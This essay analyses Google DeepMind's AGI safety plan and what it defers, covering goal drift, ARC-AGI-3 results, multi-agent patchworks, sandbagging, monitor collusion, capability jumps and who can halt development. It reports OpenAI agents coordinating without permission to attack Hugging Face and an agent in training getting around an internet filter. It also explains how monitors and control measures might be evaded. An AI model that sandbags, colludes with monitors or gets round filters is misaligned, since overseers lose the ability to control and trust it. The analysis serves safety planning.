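Shah and colleagues defer goal drift because they judged learning during use to be far too weak to cause it. They cite Cotra's 2020 forecast that AI would probably lag behind people for a long time in meta-learning, or learning how to learn. They also note that current networks can process a lot of text in parallel during training but, in exchange, can't do much reasoning in sequence. They name ARC-AGI, which was designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of the same skill. They say it is important to keep monitoring meta-learning, but in Section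 2 they don't say who should do this or which result should end the deferral.

In theory, learning during use is central to intelligence. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, updates its beliefs after every observation. Genewein and colleagues explain that the right comparison for AIXI is therefore the process that trains a language model, because the finished model's weights no longer change. Goal drift seems remote only because current models can't learn this way during use, an ability many researchers are trying to give them.

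### ARC-AGI from 2025 to 2026

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Version 2 uses harder rules, often several that interact.

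Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. People can solve all of the games, and an AI system loses points if it needs more actions than they do.

| Version | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | May 2025 | about 3% |
| 2 | September 2026 | 95% |
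| 3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 3 | July 2026 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 3 | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard setup) |
| 3 | September 2026 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management) |

The version 3 results come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. It published GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The higher score depends on features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a game. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

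The sign the plan said to watch therefore changed from reassuring to worrying within about half a year. If Google DeepMind had chosen a 30% score on version 3 as its signal to start work on goal drift, it would have had only six weeks between Claude Opus 5's result and GPT-6 Astra's.

### Whether the games test the right kind of learning

The plan's own standard supports taking up goal drift now. Shah and colleagues chose ARC-AGI as a test of the relevant skill, and AI systems now do well on it. Version 3 is also more relevant to goal drift than the earlier grid puzzles, because a player has to discover a game's goal from experience. An agent that can do this might also revise its understanding of a goal it already has.

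But the games are short, and a model with fixed weights doesn't carry what it learned into its next job unless someone saves it. The games also use simple concepts that a model could have learned from human text, whereas an ontological crisis requires new ones. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human work may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. They think a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They also find that current models still lack continual learning, among other abilities.

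Better memory could weaken the argument about short games. An agent can keep notes, search them and add to them for months while its weights stay the same. Genewein and colleagues count such notes among the outputs that AI systems can reuse to save effort, and say that some people call this continual learning in a broad sense. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also suggests that much of the difficulty lay in managing information during the game. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one may be more relevant to judging the risk from a product that comes with memory software.

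The plan's argument about sequential reasoning has also become less reassuring. A model can partly get around the limit on sequential reasoning by writing out its steps, because each step becomes input for the next. New designs might remove more of that limit. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is roughly how much step-by-step reasoning a network can do without writing it down. Google DeepMind developed it to judge whether people can still monitor new kinds of model by reading their reasoning. The plan expected goal drift to require a change in design, and the company could also use the measure to watch for that change.

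The plan's rule defers a risk until there is evidence about the capability, and ARC-AGI now provides some, though none of this shows that goal drift is happening. For a more direct test, a developer could give an agent weeks of real work, let it keep its notes, and repeat the original alignment tests every few days with those notes loaded. If the agent's answers changed, the developer could delete parts of the notes to find out which parts caused the change.

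### Models that edit their own weights

Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up AI research by working much as human researchers do. They don't expect it to edit its own weights, so they defer the risks of self-editing. As an example of human-style research, they cite RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks for comparing AI agents with human experts. RE-Bench measures progress in this kind of research but would not show whether AI had found a different way to improve itself.

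The evidence from 2026 mostly fits their expectation. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI could improve AI: better code and designs, reusable data and knowledge, and a division of labour among specialized agents. Their current examples include tools that tune training settings, help design chips and search for algorithms, but no model that directly rewrites its own weights.

The boundary is less clear than it looks, though, because human researchers routinely change models' weights by fine-tuning them. Suppose an agent with permission to run training experiments fine-tunes a copy of itself to write better code, and the research team starts using the copy. The agent has done ordinary research, but the team is now working with a model that nobody has tested. The plan's logs and its restrictions on access to weights would help, but the company would also need a rule that treats a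 model as new whenever its weights change and requires it to pass the safety tests again.

A model can also influence its successor's weights by writing the data the successor is trained on. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that self-improvement through data has already begun. If a misaligned model used this data to sabotage its successor, the plan would treat that as a misalignment risk, which is in scope.

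Shah and colleagues postpone a related decision about how to invest more in AI-assisted safety research if automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. They argue that this depends on what future systems are good at. That is true, but it means the company will have to decide when progress is fastest and it has the least time. They also acknowledge that the plan doesn't fully cover the possibility that AI scientists will invent technologies that favour attackers over defenders.

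### Superintelligence

The plan describes superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond anything people can imagine. Shah and colleagues postpone planning for it because they don't know which capabilities it would have. They expect to rely on bootstrapping by then, which also assumes that trustworthy automated researchers will arrive far enough ahead of superintelligence to do the safety research.

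The plan gives one example of a capability it doesn't address, which is in-context learning strong enough to produce new concepts. It mentions that people already have this ability. But the plan's target is Exceptional AGI, which includes learning new skills as well as very able people do, so a system at that level would probably have the ability that the plan leaves for later.

Google DeepMind researchers have since studied superintelligence, though mainly to forecast it. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so at least ten times as fast. They describe four routes from AGI to such a system: more computation, a new paradigm, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They also can't rule out that progress will keep accelerating. Having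 four plausible routes makes superintelligence harder to put off as a distant concern.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper doesn't contain a safety plan for superintelligence. It treats keeping such systems safe and aligned as an open problem and warns that evaluation may fail first, because people can no longer provide the standard for comparison. It proposes having AI systems compete with each other and generate tests automatically. Even if these methods work, a developer would still have to find out whether a system that wins the contests is also safe.

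### Dangerous abilities from ordinary parts

The measures against misuse assume that development is centralized, so that dangerous capabilities arise in the most advanced models of large developers, who can then restrict access. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may stop being true if such capabilities come from combining several components that are each easy to reproduce. An attacker could then replace a component that refuses to help with a copy that has no safeguards.

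Suppose a cyberattack needs five skills, and each of five agents succeeds 90% of the time at its own specialty and 30% at the other four. An agent working alone would succeed 0.9 × 0.3⁴ of the time, or 0.7%. If each agent did the part it is best at, the group would succeed 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59%. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this increase, because no single agent has improved.

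*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to general intelligence. All five authors work at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, also helped write the 2025 plan. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that pass tasks to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because a cheap specialist is often good enough for a task that would be expensive to give to the most advanced model. Shared communication standards already make it easier for agents from different companies to work together.

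Such a patchwork could emerge gradually as agents acquire more skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. The second case would also challenge approximate continuity, because a small amount of new software could unlock abilities already spread across the network. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognize what had emerged. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also want to run agent markets in controlled environments, where people check important outputs before they affect the outside world.

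In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents organized without permission. According to METR's August investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident supports the concern about groups of agents, but it doesn't refute the belief in centralized development, because all the agents belonged to one developer, which could stop them.

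Open models challenge that belief more directly, because anyone can download their weights and remove their refusals. Xiaomi says its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The most advanced closed models are still ahead, so a new danger would probably appear in them first. But access restrictions delay that danger only until an open model, or a group of open models, can do the same thing. An index of general ability doesn't measure how long open models would take to match a specific dangerous skill.

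### What Google DeepMind has revised

Of the risks the plan postpones, Google DeepMind has done the most to address the one from groups of agents. In June 2026 it joined several funders in offering researchers up to $10 million to study this risk. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) warns that collective abilities can emerge suddenly, that tools to predict, measure and monitor such changes are lacking, and that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. The company expected to announce the grants in autumn 2026, so the research it is paying for has barely begun. Until that research produces results, the company can't rely on noticing the risk in time.

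Shah and Farquhar write that the 2025 paper "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". They announce no change to its five assumptions, but they do report a change in their team's priorities. The team used to avoid problems specific to current models and favour alignment methods that might scale to superintelligence. It now works more on aligning current Gemini models, partly because near-future versions might soon drive AI research themselves. This makes sense if timelines are short, but it also makes the company even more dependent on later systems to deal with superintelligence.

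Shah and Farquhar's summary doesn't mention goal drift or models that edit their own weights. This is weak evidence that nobody at the company is working on them, because the summary covers one team and some of that team's work is unpublished. Some of the research it describes, such as methods for working out an agent's beliefs and goals from its behavior, could help with goal drift. A developer could apply these methods to an agent before and after a long period of use.

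The team helped develop the Epoch Capabilities Index mainly to detect when AI progress accelerates. But an index that combines many abilities can rise steadily while one of them, such as learning in use, improves much faster. To keep its promise to watch meta-learning, Google DeepMind would have to track it separately and decide in advance which result would end the deferral.

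## What the plan offers if a jump happens

Shah and colleagues expect a very large jump in AI capabilities to bring some major problem they have not foreseen, and they consider full protection against unpredictable gains impractical. For smaller surprises, they propose an occasional emergency "crash effort" to build the missing safeguards.

Staff time alone limits the number of crash efforts. If each one occupies a safety team for six weeks, two a year take 12 weeks and leave most of the year for planned work. Nine would take 54 weeks, more than a year. The plan can therefore handle an occasional surprise of moderate size. How well it works also depends on whether the surprise appears in a model the public already uses, in a single skill of a new model, or in nearly everything a new model does.

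### A new method for a released model

Better elicitation can make a finished model more capable, often with few resources. A company's staff decide when to introduce a new method internally, but if an outsider discovers one that works through the ordinary interface, all users may suddenly have access to abilities that nobody has tested for safety. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing".

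The plan cites a twentyfold improvement on a cybersecurity benchmark, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) achieved with methods that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. Because the maximum score was 100%, the score before the improvement must have been 5% or less. A developer who saw only that lower score could reasonably have concluded that the model was almost useless to hackers.

The developer would not see the jump in its records, because its training computation has not changed. It would probably learn of the method from its users, or from what they did with the model. A monitor can compare a person's requests with their earlier ones and with other people's, so a sudden shift to long automated sessions might stand out. Shah and colleagues borrow a similar warning sign from banks, which look for abrupt changes in an account's activity. Attackers can make detection harder by splitting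 a harmful task into many requests that each look harmless.

The company can use several measures to respond quickly because they run on its own servers. Probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, take little compute, and staff can make them stricter while the model is in use. The company can also end suspicious conversations, limit risky functions to vetted users, or switch a suspicious user to a weaker model. It would have to retest the weaker model first, since the new method might improve that model too.

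Stricter monitoring can soon exceed the company's capacity. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, and a fast monitor sends 0.1% of them, or 10,000, to a slower, more accurate one. After the discovery, staff lower the threshold so that the fast monitor sends 2%, or 200,000 requests a day, which is 20 times the slower monitor's usual load. Until the company adds capacity, it has to let most of these requests through without the second check or block them, and most of the people it blocks will have done nothing wrong.

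Shah and colleagues recommend re-evaluating safeguards periodically as new attacks appear. A method that spreads within days needs a faster response. For example, a company could commit in advance to running the tests a new model would get whenever a published technique has a large effect, and to keeping access restricted until the results are in.

The company can also search harder for such methods before release. Shah and colleagues think it is probably too conservative to put in more effort than an attacker would, but they don't settle how much effort is right. Thousands of users experimenting for months may together put in far more effort than any single attacker, who can then copy what they find.

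None of the emergency measures work on a model whose weights are public. Albanie told Filan that the developer of an open model can't shut off access when someone discovers a dangerous use, though he thought society might still decide that openness is worth the risk. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Mowshowitz presumes that Google justifies releasing its open Gemma models on the grounds that they can't do serious harm. For an open model, that has to remain true under every elicitation method discovered while the model is still in use.

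### One skill leaps ahead

Suppose a new model is far better than its predecessor at finding flaws in industrial control software, but no better at anything else. Google DeepMind would notice before release if it had a suitable test. Shah and colleagues favour tests with milestones, where a model that completes four of an attack's ten stages scores higher than one that completes two. They decide which tests to build based on threat modeling, their analysis of possible attackers.

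Filan asked what happens when nobody has anticipated the danger. He used an example he attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone could make a powerful explosive by microwaving sand. If people learned something like that from a model before its developer understood the danger, the developer would not know which requests the model should refuse, which ability to suppress or what to monitor. Albanie agreed that these measures depend on explicit threat modeling, and said that developers have to scan continuously for new risks. A company with the most capable model could use it to look for them before anyone else had a comparable model.

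Securing the model's weights and limiting who can use it give some protection even when nobody has identified the danger. The other measures against misuse can only start once someone has identified it, and some then take much longer than others.

- Monitoring: if the monitor is a language model that follows written instructions, staff can add the new danger to them almost at once.
- Refusal training: this needs new examples and a further round of training. Shah and colleagues also cite evidence that most of its effect comes from changing the first few words of an answer, which makes it easy to get around.
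- Capability suppression: some methods edit a finished model, but researchers dispute whether they really remove knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data means training the model again. Another technique, gradient routing, confines an unwanted ability to one part of the network, which the developer can then delete, but it has to be in place before training starts.

Staged release can allow time for the slower measures. The company would first release a weaker version, or one without certain tools, and study how people misuse it. Meanwhile, it could give power companies the full model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If they needed three months, the company would have to hold back the full model from the public for that long, and the delay would help only as long as no competitor released a model with the same skill.

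Shah and colleagues consider narrow leaps tolerable because a model's other abilities will probably limit what it can do. This argument is weakest for skills that help a model defeat its safeguards. For example, a model that became much more persuasive could win a debate with a false argument even if it were no better at science or planning. The judge would then reward the false argument, and further training would make the model more likely to use such arguments.

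The same problem affects the argument that a model is too weak to hide its goals. To hide its goals, a model has to understand its situation, work out that hiding them would help, and act subtly enough to avoid notice. The argument holds as long as the model lacks one of these abilities. If it already has two of them, a jump in the third alone is enough to make the argument fail.

### General ability leaps during training

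Suppose a company tests intermediate versions of a model during training. The model's average score on a broad set of tasks rises by three points between most tests, then by thirty between two of them. If the company tested only the finished model, it might not discover the jump until after weeks of further training.

The scores might also understate the jump. A misaligned model has an incentive to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that some models could already do this in simple tests. Reinforcement learning may not bring out the hidden ability, because the model can avoid trying the actions that would be rewarded. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers is much harder for a model to resist. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several elicitation methods. If a little fine-tuning raised the score far more than careful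 prompting did, the company would have reason to suspect sandbagging.

A model can be dangerous before its release, because staff run it and may give it tools. Sandboxes, logs and limited permissions already apply at this stage, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind also set out a plan for the AI agents it uses internally. A stronger protection is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. Shah and colleagues consider this easier with a finished model than during training, when it requires larger changes to the infrastructure and makes errors harder to diagnose. A jump during training could therefore produce a very capable model before this protection was in place.

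The company would also have trouble choosing a monitor. Shah and colleagues suggest using a weaker model that the company trusts to check a stronger one that it doesn't. After a jump in general capability, the best trusted model might no longer understand what it was checking. A copy of the new model would understand, but it might help the original hide misbehavior.

Staff can make such collusion harder by rewording the model's outputs and removing irrelevant details before the copy sees them, which leaves the two fewer ways to signal to each other. They can also slip in examples of real work, slightly altered to include a harmful step, and check whether the copy reports them. Collusion has to be very reliable to succeed. If the copy independently lets each harmful step pass half the time, a ten-step attack gets through only about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001).

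After a jump, the company's earlier tests would be weaker evidence that its defenses work. A human red team's failure to get past the safeguards is evidence that the safeguards stop attacks people can devise, but little evidence that they would stop a model that can devise better ones. The company could ask the new model to attack the safeguards, but a misaligned model might hold back its best ideas.

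The plan has no procedure for examining a model that may be more capable than its examiners. A cautious procedure might start by denying the model tools and network access, let only a few staff read its answers, and add permissions one at a time. These steps are ordinary applications of the plan's second line of defense, but somebody has to choose their order beforehand, because people who have just built an unusually capable model will be eager to use it.

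### How the measures fail

Some of the plan's measures stop providing protection as soon as capability jumps, while others keep working but may be too weak for the new model.

| Measure | Effect of a jump |
|---|---|
| Safety case based on inability | It lapses once the model can cause the harm |
| Amplified oversight and robust training | They may still work, but nobody has tested them on such a capable model |
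| Monitoring | It continues, but it may miss unfamiliar dangers or run out of capacity |
| Access limits | They continue, but the company approved its users for a weaker model |
| Weight security | It continues, but the weights are now worth more to a thief |
| Staged release | It can stop a wider release, but it can't undo one that has already happened |

The easiest safety case to make is inability, which argues that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Shah and colleagues expect that this case may stop applying soon, even without a jump. Mowshowitz would accept only inability arguments for now, although he also expects them to fade. He worries that testers will miss dangerous abilities because they run the model with the wrong surrounding software. A company that relies on inability alone has no safety case after a jump. It could prepare by building and testing a case based on its safeguards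 while the model is still too weak to need one.

Amplified oversight is harder to assess because nobody knows what the gap between people and a much more capable system will look like. Current experiments only imitate that gap. Mowshowitz suggests a more direct test: have people who can't program evaluate code with AI help. Researchers could vary the gap by choosing judges with different levels of skill.

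In a similar test that Shah and colleagues cite, Rein (2024) had language models debate about code in front of human judges with no coding experience, and the results were mostly negative. Shah and colleagues also cite Irving and Askell's 2019 suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. If that minimum exists and rises with the difficulty of the work, a jump could leave human judges below it even if the judges and the method stay the same. One way a company can prepare for a jump now is to run experiments with judges of different skill, which could show roughly where that happens.

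Robust training has a similar weakness, because a much more capable model will get into situations nobody thought to include in the training. It may also be better at recognizing when it is being trained, so its good behavior there would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues describe future safety cases that might be less sensitive to a jump. A mathematical proof that a system will never take a certain action would hold however capable the system was, as long as the proof covered the new version. Such proofs are currently feasible only for small neural networks. An argument from a model's internal processes might also help, for example if a particular process always became active before the model deceived someone. But a new model might deceive people through a different process, so researchers would have to validate the argument again.

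The plan favors methods that can be ready soon, which leaves little room for theoretical work. That is a sensible choice if capability grows smoothly, because Google DeepMind can keep adapting its practical methods. If a large jump happens, the company will have many methods that worked on the previous model and little theory for predicting which of them still work.

### Who can stop development

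When safeguards no longer match a model's ability, the remaining option is to stop development. Albanie told Filan this as his own understanding of the plan, not as company policy.

The paper's extended abstract and its sections on continuity and safety cases contain no commitment to halt. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues point out that never building AGI would prevent its harms, but they reject this option because it would give up enormous benefits. This argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which would only delay the benefits.

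The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, came closest to a commitment. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. The second option meant the company did not have to stop. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists that version as defunct in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

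Version 3.1, the latest, doesn't require a halt either, because its rules on "further development" let Google DeepMind train the next model without a convincing safety case for using the current one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the document's new governance section "thin". In September 2026, Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, supported slowing AI development, but that does not bind the company to stop after a surprise.

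OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are an example of halting after a surprise, although the surprise was its agents' behavior, not a measured jump in capability. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were likely responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

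On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted that run, an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September, the company had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

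A leading company can therefore halt its most valuable work without a law forcing it to. But OpenAI's first pause came only after its agents had attacked another company, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. The new incident so soon after work resumed suggests the first pause did not fix enough. The condition for ending the second pause is also vague, because OpenAI itself decides when it is confident.

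The second pause was better suited to a jump in one respect, because it covered training and also the use of models with tools. Ending a training run doesn't reduce the risk from a released model that a new elicitation method has made more dangerous, or from a very capable model already inside the company. The company has to restrict the service it sells in the first case, and stop its own staff from using the model in the second.

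Competition makes this harder. Shah and colleagues note that restraint by careful developers may accomplish little if a careless one races ahead. A company that stops alone loses time to its competitors, and it may not know whether they have made the same discovery. This is a reason for developers to agree on the conditions for a pause before a jump happens, when no company yet knows whether it will be the one to stop.

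### Whether to plan for jumps at all

Mowshowitz wants companies to plan for a sudden leap before it happens. He describes Google's current answer as pushing a "big red alarm button". He argues that even a button requires rules about who can push it, when they have to, and what happens next. There will be little time and a lot of pressure to carry on, so the company needs strong commitments in advance. He writes that "there can't be no plan at all", though he doesn't expect it to be as detailed as the other plans.

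Shah and colleagues have a good reason not to build full defenses against every possible capability, since safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous ability works. A company that tried to defend against a system that could do anything would never finish, and it would have less money for dangers it could already foresee.

That reply doesn't address Mowshowitz's main criticism, however. Even without knowing what the next model will be able to do, a company can decide who may halt a training run, which score would trigger a halt, how to move users back to an earlier model, and who has to agree before work resumes. These decisions take far less work than a complete set of safeguards, and they would be useful in all three cases.

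The main drawback would be false alarms. If the rules caused two unnecessary two-week halts a year, the company would lose about 8% of its development time. That is a lot in a close race, and managers would be tempted to raise the threshold after the first false alarm. They could lose less time by halting in stages. For example, they could first remove a model's tools for two days while staff repeated the most important tests, then halt fully only if the tests confirmed the jump.

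Rehearsals would show whether the rules worked. A company could tell staff without warning that the current model had just shown a dangerous ability, then time how long they took to restrict it. If moving all users to an earlier model took four days, an elicitation method that spread in one day would be widely available well before the move was finished. The company could then fix the delay before a real emergency.

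Mowshowitz also worries that choices which look good today could make it impossible to change course later. Relying on AI may be one such choice. If a company's agents do most of its programming and run its monitors, switching them off stops the investigation as well as the development. To be able to halt, the company would need people who can still do the essential safety work themselves, or an older and weaker model that it has already tested for that work.

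Even good rules would not help if a model escaped before anyone noticed the jump. The company therefore needs to test models during training and strictly limit new ones from the start, even without evidence of a jump.
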